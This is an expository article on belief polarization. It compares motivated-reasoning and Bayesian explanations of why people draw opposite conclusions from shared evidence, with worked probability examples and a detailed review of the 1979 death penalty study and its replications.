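# Why the same information pushes people to opposite conclusions: motivated reasoning and rational explanations compared

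## What it means for shared evidence to divide people

Belief polarization occurs when two people on opposite sides of a question see the same evidence and each grows more confident of their own side. Suppose two neighbours, Ruth and Daniel, read the same newspaper report of a study in which researchers found a new vaccine safe. Ruth already thought the vaccine was probably safe and is now almost sure of it. Daniel had doubts, and the report deepens them because he suspects that somebody is covering up a problem. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues describe a similar case in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, where a favourable study is consistent both with safe vaccines and honest scientists and with unsafe vaccines and scientists who manipulate their data.

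Psychologists have studied the pattern since the 1970s, and the best-known experiment, on the death penalty, dates from 1979. Many of them considered it simply irrational. Ross and Anderson wrote in 1982 that it conflicted with any imaginable sound way of processing evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) quote and dispute this claim in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. The subject has since drawn wider attention because of politics. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans attributed partisan disagreement over basic facts mainly to different interpretations of the same information.

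### Bayes' rule and the direction of belief

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a person's degree of belief in a claim. The degree of belief before the evidence is the prior, and the degree of belief afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where someone who thinks a claim 80% likely gives it odds of 4 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

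The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, as the person judges them. Suppose both neighbours think the report is three times as likely if the vaccine is safe as if it is not. Ruth's odds that the vaccine is safe rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to 12 to 1 (92%). Daniel's rise from 1 to 4 (20%) to 3 to 4 (43%).

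Both had to move up, because the formula multiplies each person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Two people who share a likelihood ratio therefore move in the same direction whatever they thought at the start, unless one of them was already certain. Daniel's scepticism can keep him below 50%, but it can't make evidence that raises the other person's belief lower his.

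The result also holds for questions with more than two possible answers, such as how well a child reads on a scale from poor to excellent. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011) proved in *Polarization and Ambiguity* that no observation can shift the higher opinion up and the lower one down if both people use Bayes' rule and agree on how probable each observation would be at each point on the scale.

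### Kinds of belief change

Different starting points alone can explain much of what looks like polarization. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans read a study supporting human-caused climate change, and all of them initially give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne, a Democrat, raises her odds that humans are causing climate change from 0.5:1 to 1.5:1, or from 33% to 60%. Rita, a Republican, goes from 1% to 3%. They still disagree, but this is not a sign of bias in either of them, since one modest study cannot close so wide a gap.

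Their beliefs have also moved further apart, from 32 percentage points to 57. This is divergence in the ordinary sense, even though both women moved towards the same conclusion. The gap has not changed on the odds scale, because Daphne's odds were fifty times Rita's both before and after the study. A researcher who only counted believers would find one new believer among the Democrats and none among the Republicans. Kahan adds two Republicans, Ron and Rose, who had read the study before the experiment began. It gives them no new evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and their beliefs don't change, and the gap between the party averages grows again.

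Two people who follow Bayes' rule move in opposite directions on the same evidence only if one's likelihood ratio is above 1 and the other's is below it. They may move closer together, as when one falls from 80% to 60% and the other climbs from 20% to 40%, or they may move apart. Jern and colleagues showed that any set of relationships between claim and evidence that allows Bayesians to move closer in some cases also allows them to move apart in others. This rules out the view, common among older writers, that moving closer is sometimes sensible but moving apart is always foolish.

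Belief polarization is narrower still, because the two people must also start on opposite sides. If one friend goes from 70% to 80% confident in a claim while another drops from 60% to 55%, their beliefs diverge, but this isn't belief polarization because both started out thinking the claim more likely true than false, and both still do.

### Different beliefs about something else

In one family of explanations, two people both follow Bayes' rule but assign different likelihood ratios to the same report because they differ in some auxiliary belief. This is a belief about something other than the disputed claim that changes how the evidence bears on that claim. Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player,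 while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is better.

The vaccine report can work in the same way. Suppose that Ruth and Daniel agree on how researchers behave. Honest ones would report a safe vaccine as safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one as safe 10% of the time. Dishonest ones would publish a reassuring study 80% of the time if the vaccine were unsafe, having something to hide, and only 40% of the time if it were safe. The neighbours differ in how likely they think it that these researchers are honest, and each averages over the two possibilities:

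| | Belief that the researchers are honest | Probability of the report if the vaccine is safe | Probability of the report if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the vaccine is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5 | from 80% to 95% |
| Daniel | 10% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | from 20% to 13% |

The two have polarized, and neither needed to want a particular answer. For the announcement to make Daniel more doubtful that the vaccine is safe, he has to think a reassuring report is more likely when something is wrong. Simple distrust would not be enough, because if he were sure the researchers would announce a safe vaccine whatever they found, the announcement would be equally likely whether or not the vaccine was safe, and his view would not change.

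Only some background beliefs can have this effect. Jern and colleagues assumed that two people agree on how the relevant factors are connected and differ only in their priors about them, then worked out which arrangements of those factors allow opposite movement. A general suspicion of new vaccines would lower Daniel's prior, but it wouldn't change his likelihood ratio, because it bears on the report only through the vaccine's safety. A belief about the researchers' honesty bears on the report separately from the vaccine's safety, which makes it possible for the same report to move two people in opposite directions.

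Trust matters even more when some of the evidence supports a claim and some counts against it. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter consider two jurors who learn that police found a suitable weapon in the defendant's house and that the DNA on the body is not the defendant's. In their models, the jurors' opinions about guilt can move in opposite directions if they trust the sources to different degrees, even if they started with the same opinion. A difference in their starting opinions is not enough on its own.

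The auxiliary belief may also be about another disputed question. In Danenberg's main example, two people hold views on whether liberal or conservative policies are best for the economy and for immigration. The first gives a probability of 3/8 to "liberal on both", 1/8 to "conservative on both" and 1/4 to each mixture; the second swaps the first two probabilities. Both then learn only that the same side is right on both issues, which rules out the mixtures. The first person's belief in the liberal answer rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue, and the second person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. They agree on how the news bears on each pair of answers. But for the economy alone, their likelihood ratios for the liberal answer are 9/5 and 5/9, because each uses an opinion about immigration to interpret the news. Danenberg proves that Bayesians can remain split in this way on every issue at once through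 an endless run of further evidence of the same kind, but the proof doesn't establish how often political news has this structure.

### Wanting a conclusion

The older explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people's reasoning is biased towards the conclusion they want to reach. Psychologists distinguish an accuracy motive, the wish to reach whichever conclusion is true, from a directional motive, the wish to reach one particular conclusion. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) treat the two motives as separate, so a person may feel both strongly, or neither. Motivated reasoning in the usual sense occurs when the directional motive is stronger.

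The economist Michael Thaler gives the idea a mathematical form. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds a third term to Bayes' rule, which in odds form becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor acts like an extra piece of evidence. It is above 1 when a person wants the claim to be true, below 1 when they want it to be false, and exactly 1 when they have no directional motive. In Thaler's model, its logarithm is the difference between how attractive the person finds the claim and how attractive they find its denial, multiplied by a number for how susceptible they are to such feelings.

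Hutmacher and colleagues mention a coffee drinker who hears of a study linking coffee to bad health. Suppose the drinker starts at odds of 1 to 2 that coffee is harmful, or 33%, and recognises that the finding is three times as likely if coffee is harmful as if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives 3 to 2, or 60%. This is the Bayesian benchmark, the posterior that follows from the drinker's own prior and likelihoods. If the wish that coffee were harmless multiplies these odds by a motive factor of one half, they fall to 3 to 4, or 43%, so the drinker worries more than before but less than the evidence warrants. Only a factor below one third, the inverse of the likelihood ratio, leaves the drinker less worried than before the news. A factor of one sixth, for example, gives 1 to 4, or 20%. If a friend who never drinks coffee goes from 67% to 86% by Bayes' rule on the same news, the two have polarized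 in that case, though only the drinker had a motive.

Motives and auxiliary beliefs can also work together. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models people who want to think well of a politician and adjust their view of the newspapers that report on the politician to fit that wish. Daniel might distrust the researchers for a similar reason.

Confirmation bias is easy to mistake for motivated reasoning. In confirmation bias, people weigh evidence by how well it fits what they already believe, whereas in motivated reasoning they weigh it by what they want. Kahan points out that confirmation bias is compatible with Bayes' rule, which requires multiplying prior odds by the likelihood ratio but doesn't specify how to determine that ratio. However, as Kahan notes elsewhere, people who base the weight of new evidence entirely on their priors will never correct a mistake. Those who do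 so only in part will be slow to reach the truth.

Outside the laboratory, people's motives and prior beliefs usually favor the same conclusion. A person's political loyalties shape both what they believe about gun control and how they receive the next study of it, so the weight they give the study will match their prior belief even if that belief had no effect on their judgment. This makes it hard to distinguish the effects of motives and beliefs in real data. Kahan looks for cases where explanations based on motives and on prior beliefs predict different results. Most people have no prior opinion about the risks of nanotechnology, so confirmation bias gives no reason to expect a partisan split, but people given information about it in an experiment divided along political lines. In another experiment, people with strong free-market sympathies rated evidence of global warming as stronger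 after they read about geoengineering, a technical remedy that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. The remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, but it makes the conclusion easier for them to accept. This result counts against confirmation bias as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against an explanation based on auxiliary beliefs, because the readers may also have come to see climate scientists as less hostile to business and trusted them more.

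### Differences in what people have to decide

A third family of explanations is decision-based. In these accounts, beliefs diverge because people differ in what they gain or lose by taking in information or acting on it. The family includes three rather different ideas.

The first concerns what people choose to examine. Examining evidence takes effort, and nobody reads everything available. *Inattention and belief polarization* (Nimark and Sundaresan, 2019) shows that Bayesians who must choose their sources pick ones likely to reinforce their priors, and that those with firm enough opinions choose to learn nothing. In the model presented in *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024), even people with identical priors can come to believe different things if they value the status quo differently, because they then want to know different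 things about a proposed change. In both models, people absorb different evidence even though the same evidence is available to everyone.

Baliga and colleagues propose that shared evidence can divide people because they hedge against unknown probabilities. They consider a person who must predict a quantity that is either 0 or 1, loses the square of the error, and dislikes not knowing the probabilities. Predicting one half loses the same amount either way, so it removes all exposure to the unknown. Before any signal arrives, the person plans a prediction for each possible signal. Someone who leans heavily towards 1 might plan to predict 0.8 after a signal that favours neither answer (a likelihood ratio of 1). Once that signal arrives, the person can no longer count on a better one to move the prediction towards the truth, so 0.8 looks dangerous and one half becomes more attractive. To keep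 to the plan, the person must now believe in 1 more firmly than before. By the same reasoning, someone who leans heavily towards 0 moves closer to 0, so the two end up further apart. The effect never appears after the strongest signals in either direction. It also requires people to adjust their beliefs to stand by their earlier plans, which is a demanding assumption for voters watching a debate.

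The remaining idea is that people value some beliefs for their own sake. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, include confidence in one's own abilities, moral self-esteem, hope and religious faith among these beliefs. The benefit of holding a belief, apart from whether it is true, is called belief utility. People trade it off against accuracy, usually without noticing. This idea overlaps with motivated reasoning and gives a reason for it. Thaler's motive factor does not depend on such a reason, because people in that model distort what they learn whether or not they gain from it.

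### Two meanings of "rational"

Writers on this subject use "rational" in two senses, and some of their disputes come from mixing them. The first sense is forming beliefs in a way that tends to make them accurate, and the second is doing what serves one's goals. Jern and colleagues use the first sense when they defend belief polarization on the grounds that it can follow from Bayes' rule. Gelpí and colleagues observe that motivated reasoning may be irrational in the first sense but rational in the second, if it preserves beliefs that are good for a person's well-being or social standing.

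Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, makes the strongest case of this kind. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate or on policy, so being wrong about it does that citizen no harm. Holding an opinion that offends friends and colleagues can do the citizen a lot of harm. Each person therefore benefits from reading the evidence as their group does, and people who reason well can use their skill to do so. The outcome is bad for everyone, because a society in which all citizens do this will be slow to agree on facts it needs.

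Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior belief in light of new evidence but leaves open where that belief came from. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore object to treating it as a complete standard of rationality about truth, since weighing new evidence against old is only as sound as the way a person gathered the old evidence. Someone who chose sources because they were agreeable can apply the rule correctly and remain far from the truth.

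## The death penalty experiment of 1979

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, a study in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. They predicted that each side would accept the findings it agreed with, find fault with the rest, and end up more convinced than before rather than less sure.

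### What the students read and reported

The researchers first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class, asking whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the relevant research supported their view. The researchers then chose 48 students with strong views and consistent answers to all three questions. Half supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* because they later repeated it.

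Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states that had the death penalty with states that did not. Guess and Coppock adapted a study of the state-comparison kind for their own experiment. In their version, the murder rate was higher in the death penalty state in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. Critics complained that a different ten pairs might have given the opposite result. The study's fictional researchers replied that they had tried a different set and found the same pattern in seven of ten.

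The researchers varied which conclusion students read first and which research method supported it. Some students read that a comparison of states had shown that the death penalty deterred murder, and others read that the same kind of comparison had shown no deterrence. If supporters of the death penalty as a group rated the study that found no deterrence lower, dislike of its method alone could not explain the rating.

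Students first saw a card that gave only a study's result. They rated how much it had changed their attitude to the death penalty and their belief in its deterrent effect, on scales from −8 to +8. They then read about the study's method and criticisms of it, and rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, also from −8 to +8. After writing a short essay to explain their answers, they rated the change in their views again. They then repeated these steps for the other study.

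| Average answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: deterrence study | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: no-deterrence study | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: deterrence study | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: no-deterrence study | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Change in belief in deterrence, result only: deterrence study | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Change in belief in deterrence, result only: no-deterrence study | −0.9 | −1.6 |
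| Change in belief in deterrence, with details and criticisms: deterrence study | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Change in belief in deterrence, with details and criticisms: no-deterrence study | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Change in belief in deterrence, both studies together | 1.4 | −1.8 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them, although the opponents were not very impressed by either. By the end, supporters said they believed more strongly in deterrence and opponents said they believed in it less. Supporters also moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty itself, and opponents moved 1.7 points further against it.

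When the students had seen only a study's result, both supporters and opponents shifted their views toward its finding, though they shifted further when they liked it. Their views began to move in opposite directions once they had read the study's details and criticisms of it. Supporters then said that even the study that found no deterrence had made them more certain that the death penalty is a deterrent.

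### What was wrong with the students' reasoning

If two studies are equally strong and point in opposite directions, Bayes' rule would normally leave a reader's belief where it was. For example, likelihood ratios of 3 for one study and 1/3 for the other multiply to 1. Many psychologists therefore took the experiment's result as evidence of irrationality.

The three psychologists accepted that people may reasonably doubt a study whose result surprises them, since someone with good grounds for a belief also has grounds for suspecting a study that contradicts it. MacCoun's later review, *Biases in the interpretation and use of research results* (1998), similarly counts some biased readings of research as defensible. The students had used their beliefs to decide which study to trust, and the psychologists faulted them only for then using that judgment to strengthen the same beliefs.

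A supporter of the death penalty can rate two studies with opposite findings very differently without making any mistake. Suppose the supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty is a deterrent and a 50% chance that any given study is sound. Suppose also that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. The supporter should then judge a study that finds deterrence 60% likely to be sound, and one that finds no deterrence only 34% likely.

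The supporter's low opinion of the unwelcome study doesn't justify becoming more confident, however. Taking sound and unsound studies together, a finding of deterrence has a probability of 70% if deterrence is real and 30% if it is not, and these figures are reversed for a finding of no deterrence. The likelihood ratios, 7/3 and 3/7, cancel out, so after both studies the supporter should still be at 80%. To go higher, the supporter would have to use the low opinion of the unwelcome study to move its likelihood ratio closer to 1. That would count the prior twice, because the low opinion came from the prior.

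### The motivated reading

One explanation is that the students wanted their side to be right. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave the most influential account of how such a wish could affect reasoning. It described a mechanism in response to earlier critics, who had objected that people may reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible.

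In this account, people with a directional motive try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer of the conclusion they want. They search their memory for facts that support it and for rules of inference that would lead to it. If they don't find enough, they may combine what they know into new beliefs. They accept the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may come up with a theory about why people with their personality do well. People feel objective because they don't notice that their wishes have guided the search. They also don't notice that they could have used other things they know to make a case for the opposite conclusion.

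A supporter of the death penalty in the 1979 experiment might have reasoned as follows. The first card says that murder rates are higher in states with the death penalty. With no objection yet, the supporter becomes a little less sure of deterrence. The supporter then reads the details of the study and, wanting to be right about deterrence, thinks of rules it breaks: the sample is too small, and the researchers did not choose the states at random or control for important differences between them. These rules are all legitimate, and Kunda reports that the students did raise objections of this kind. The bias comes from applying them mainly to the unwelcome study. Once the supporter has discounted that study, the evidence from the two studies together seems to favour deterrence.

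The need for a plausible case limits what people can believe. Kunda noted that the students were swayed by a single result before they saw any criticisms of it, and concluded that people accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it. But the experimenters supplied the criticisms, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have thought of them on their own.

Better evidence on that point comes from an experiment by Ginossar and Trope that Kunda describes. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness said the car was green. People usually ignore how common green cars are when they judge whether the witness was right. But participants who had to answer as the green car company's lawyer used this information, and thought the witness much less likely to be right when green cars were rare. The role gave them a reason to look for a rule that would help their case.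 Kunda admits, however, that the role may instead have made them think harder in general, which would also have led them to the rule.

Kunda also conceded that the ratings in the 1979 experiment could reflect prior beliefs instead of motives. To separate the two, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. This is much stronger evidence of a motive than the death penalty study, because the people who doubted the article were the ones with something to fear if it was true.

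Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, applied Kunda's theory to politics. They proposed that an issue such as gun control triggers a feeling of like or dislike before a person has time to think, and that this feeling drives the search for arguments. They ran two experiments with 262 Stony Brook University students in total. Participants rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action, taken from real political organisations. Taber and Lodge repeatedly instructed them to put their feelings aside and be fair.

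Participants with strong opinions and those who knew the most about politics still rated arguments on their own side as stronger. Participants also spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, by only a second or two on average but by four to seven seconds among those with strong opinions or good political knowledge. In the second experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments. They had many more thoughts about arguments from the other side, and almost all of these thoughts were hostile. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with, try more often to refute them and rate them as weaker.

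These findings support Kunda's claim that people work to reject what they don't want to believe, but they are weaker evidence about why. Someone who only cared about accuracy might also spend longer on an argument that conflicted with everything they knew, just as a shopkeeper looks longer at a banknote that seems odd. The finding that knowledgeable people were more biased doesn't show which explanation is right, since knowledge helps people rebut bad arguments as well as good ones.

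### The Bayesian reading

In the earlier calculation, the two studies cancelled out because the supporter had no belief about research that would give one more weight than the other. Jern and colleagues added such a belief by assuming that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that each student thinks most experts hold the opposite view.

Their example has two readers, Alice and Bob. Alice assigns a probability of 0.8 to deterrence being real and 0.2 to experts accepting it. Bob's probabilities are the reverse, 0.2 and 0.8. They agree on how likely a study is to find deterrence in each case. The probability is 0.9 if deterrence is real and experts accept it, and 0.1 if it is not real and experts reject it. If the experts are wrong in either direction, their expectations influence the result in the opposite direction from the facts, and the probability is 0.5.

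Alice and Bob then learn that one study found deterrence and another did not. The probability of this pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong.

| Is deterrence real? | Do experts accept it? | Alice's prior | Bob's prior | Probability of one study each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Yes | No | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
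| No | Yes | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

When we multiply each of Alice's priors by the probability in the last column, the two rows in which deterrence is real total 0.174 and the other two total 0.024. Her posterior that deterrence is real is therefore 0.174 / (0.174 + 0.024), or about 0.88, up from 0.80. The same calculation takes Bob from 0.20 to about 0.12. The mixed evidence has moved them further apart, although both followed Bayes' rule.

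Conflicting results suggest that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks experts reject deterrence, so the results give her a reason to believe in it, while Bob thinks experts accept it and draws the opposite conclusion. The pair of studies has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of deterrence for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. Neither counts a prior twice, because the extra shift in their views comes from a separate belief about experts.

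The model also reproduces some details of the 1979 results. After the deterrence study alone, Alice would rise to 0.93 and Bob to 0.33. After the other study alone, they would fall to 0.67 and 0.07. Each moves in the direction of the study, as the students did when they had seen only its result. Alice also reacts more to the study she agrees with, which triples her odds, than to the other, which halves them. But among students who read the deterrence study first, supporters became slightly surer of deterrence after the study that found none, which can't happen in the model. Lord and colleagues didn't report how much the answers varied, so this discrepancy may be due to chance.

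A more serious difficulty is that Alice and Bob must both think the experts disagree with them. If Alice instead gave a probability of 0.8 to experts accepting deterrence, and Bob 0.2, the same two studies would bring them closer together, with Alice falling to 0.69 and Bob rising to 0.31. The 1979 survey asked students whether research supported their view, and the researchers selected those whose answers were consistent. The students in the experiment therefore probably thought the research supported their view. Someone could believe this and still think most experts disagree, but the combination is odd, and the model works only if it is common in both groups.

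Jern and colleagues offer another model that avoids this problem, in which the students think of deterrence as having one of four strengths, from very weak to very strong, and call the death penalty effective if the true strength is in the upper half. A study reports the true strength with a probability of 0.7 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. If one study reports a very weak effect and another a very strong one, the two middle strengths become much less likely, leaving mainly the two extremes. Alice had thought a very strong effect six times as likely as a very weak one, so her belief that the death penalty is effective rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.15. For their beliefs to diverge in this way, both need only hold fairly extreme views and take the studies to be reporting extreme results.

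Jern and colleagues present both models as possible explanations and don't claim that the students reasoned in either way. They argue that the 1979 results cannot prove irrationality while such explanations remain open. The economists Benoît and Dubra (2016) likewise argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that the result is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias. None of this directly counts against Kunda's account. A student might have had a motive, an unusual view of experts, or both, and the experiment measured neither.

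### How often people polarize

Both readings assume that the students' beliefs moved apart. The evidence for this is only indirect, because the researchers asked students how much they thought they had changed instead of comparing their opinions on the same scale before and after. People who have just written an essay defending their view may feel surer of it, and say so, even if they would still give the same answer to the original question.

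*The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) tested this in four studies. Participants again gave higher ratings to essays they agreed with. On capital punishment, they also said their attitudes had become more extreme, but a comparison of their attitudes before and after found no polarization. On affirmative action, they didn't even report becoming more extreme.

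Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, argued that researchers had been treating two different changes as one. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao count as genuine polarization. Others start with no opinion and settle on a moderate one. They found that genuine polarization happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often. Their data also suggested that thinking about the topic, rather than the new evidence, changed people's attitudes. If so, some of the students in 1979 might have become more extreme without reading either study.

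Taber and Lodge accepted the criticism of self-reports but thought the failed replications were also flawed. Many had used dull arguments and measured attitudes with a single question. People with the strongest views start near the end of such a question's scale, so they have little room to become more extreme. Taber and Lodge asked six questions before and after participants read the arguments, and did find polarization among those who had strong opinions, knew a lot about politics or had rated the arguments in a biased way. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments on affirmative action, a gap of 50 points between two people on a 100-point scale would have grown to about 63. People with weak opinions didn't polarize, and those with little political knowledge mostly didn't either. The study is good evidence that measured polarization can happen, but every participant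 read arguments, so it can't show how much of the change came from reading them and how much from thinking about the issue.

Guess and Coppock dealt with this problem by randomly assigning people to different amounts of evidence. Their experiment, run online in 2014, used updated versions of the 1979 materials. One group of 118 people read one study on each side, as the Stanford students had. When Guess and Coppock analysed this group's answers in the original way, the results closely matched those from 1979. Supporters rated the deterrence study as better conducted by 3.2 points, and opponents preferred the other study by 2.8. Supporters reported moving 2.8 points towards belief in deterrence, and opponents 3.5 points away from it.

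Other participants read two studies on the same side, or studies that supported neither side. Guess and Coppock compared all these groups to estimate the effect of each additional study. They measured belief in deterrence on a seven-point scale. Among people with moderate initial attitudes, each study that found deterrence raised this belief by about a quarter of a point, and each study that found none lowered it by about the same amount. People with extreme attitudes also moved in the direction of the evidence, although the effect of the deterrence studies on them was too small to distinguish from zero. Conservatives, who favoured the death penalty most, lowered their belief in deterrence by half a point for each study that found none. Attitudes to the death penalty itself changed less than beliefs about deterrence.

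The same participants could report moving apart even though the random comparison showed that both sides had moved in the direction of the evidence. This is a strong reason to distrust the self-reports. It doesn't prove that nobody polarized, since a few people could have moved the other way without changing the direction of the average.

Other experiments have looked for such movement by giving people evidence on one side only. *When the Shot Backfires* points out that lay readers rarely come across rival studies side by side, so this is closer to ordinary life. Mixed evidence also lets people pick out the half they like, which may hide other defences, such as avoiding unwelcome evidence altogether. Psychologists call it a backfire effect when people become more confident of a belief after reading evidence against it. Tappin and Gadsby (2019) reviewed the research in *Biased Belief in the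 Bayesian Brain* and concluded that the effect is rare. Nyhan and Reifler had reported in 2010 that American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction, but the effect did not appear when they repeated the experiment. Wood and Porter later tested 52 political topics on more than 10,000 people and found no backfire. Guess and Coppock found little sign of it on gun control in a sample of 2,122 American adults, even though the experiment ran about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando.

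Biased ratings, by contrast, are very common. *Seeing the same evidence differently*, a 2026 article in *Political Psychology*, describes them as well established. They can occur without polarization because a person can think poorly of a study and still be influenced by it, as the calculation with sound and unsound studies showed. *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* reports this pattern in an experiment. Participants rated arguments on social and political topics according to what they already believed, but their opinions moved with the direction and quality of the arguments and did not polarize. Tappin and Gadsby therefore regard biased ratings as poor evidence either for or against the view that people reason roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

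Four recent experiments in Japan include one possible case of people's views shifting in the opposite direction from the evidence. In *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists* (2023), an essay denying that the death penalty deters crime had no effect on supporters' attitudes. Information about wrongful convictions reduced support in one experiment, but a follow-up found some sign that telling people about a higher rate of wrongful convictions increased support.

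## Diagnosing a patient when nobody has a stake

The students in the 1979 experiment had feelings about the death penalty as well as beliefs about research, so we can't tell from their answers which of the two pushed them apart. Jern and colleagues tried to remove the feelings by inventing four diseases. They gave people contradictory results from two medical tests and asked what kind of disease the patient had. Participants had no reason to hope for one diagnosis over another. Under Bayes' rule, those who started from different statistics should still have moved in opposite directions.

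### When background beliefs can split people

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point represents something uncertain, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each point has a table of these probabilities. Together, the diagram and tables determine how evidence about one point should change belief in the others.

Jern and colleagues studied networks that link a disputed claim, a piece of data and one background factor. They considered two people who differ only in their priors about the variables that have no arrows leading to them. The networks fall into two families.

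In one family of networks, every path from the background beliefs to the data runs through the disputed claim, and the two people must move in the same direction. If both knew for certain that the claim was true, their background beliefs would have no further bearing on the data, so both would have to give the data the same probability. The same holds if both knew the claim was false. They therefore share a likelihood ratio. This proof works for networks of any size.

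In the other family, people can diverge because some path from the background beliefs to the data bypasses the claim. In the simplest case, a background factor is a separate cause of the data, like the researchers' honesty in the vaccine example. The factor may also affect the claim. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), Jern, Chang and Kemp imagine a detective who knows a case well. The detective may already suspect a man and notice that his alibi contains a detail only the culprit would know, while a newcomer takes the same alibi as a sign of innocence. Or the claim and the data may both depend on the factor without affecting each other, as in the medical example. Jern and colleagues suspect that all larger networks with a bypass can produce divergence too, but they have not proved it.

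Jern and colleagues use the detective's kind of network to reinterpret a 1975 study by the psychologist Batson. Participants read a story in which church leaders covered up new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Less religious readers became less certain of their religious beliefs, and more religious readers became more certain. Batson suspected a defensive reaction. Jern and colleagues suppose instead that people with a Christian worldview expect others to challenge their faith, so another challenge fits what they believe. With the probabilities they chose, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87% and a sceptic's falls from 18% to 14%. The arithmetic is sound, but the model treats the story as just another challenge to believers and leaves out what the hidden evidence was supposed to show. Defensiveness seems at least as natural an explanation.

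To check whether such examples depend on carefully picked numbers, Jern and colleagues filled in the tables at random for the three small networks with a bypass, running 20,000 trials in each of six simulations. Beliefs diverged in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the network and on how they drew the numbers. This count included shifts as small as a thousandth of a percentage point. Divergence therefore doesn't require carefully picked numbers, but these percentages don't estimate how often it happens in real life, where people's beliefs are not random numbers.

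Under Bayes' rule, if one possible outcome would make someone more confident in a claim, at least one other must make them less confident. A gambler who grows more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green is breaking this rule, and no background belief can justify it.

### Two doctors and four diseases

In the medical example, a patient has one of four diseases. L1 and L2 belong to one class, Y1 and Y2 to another, and the treatment depends only on the class. Dr A and Dr B have different statistics about how common each disease is. They agree that a test indicates the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10%. One test comes back L1 and another Y1.

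If the patient has L1, the probability of this pair of results is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and it is the same for Y1. If the patient has L2 or Y2, both tests are wrong, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| Disease | Probability of the two results | Dr A before | Dr A after | Dr B before | Dr B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.07 | 5% | 9.5% | 40% | 75.7% |
| L2 | 0.01 | 30% | 8.1% | 25% | 6.8% |
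| Y2 | 0.01 | 25% | 6.8% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Y1 | 0.07 | 40% | 75.7% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Either L disease | | 35% | 17.6% | 65% | 82.4% |

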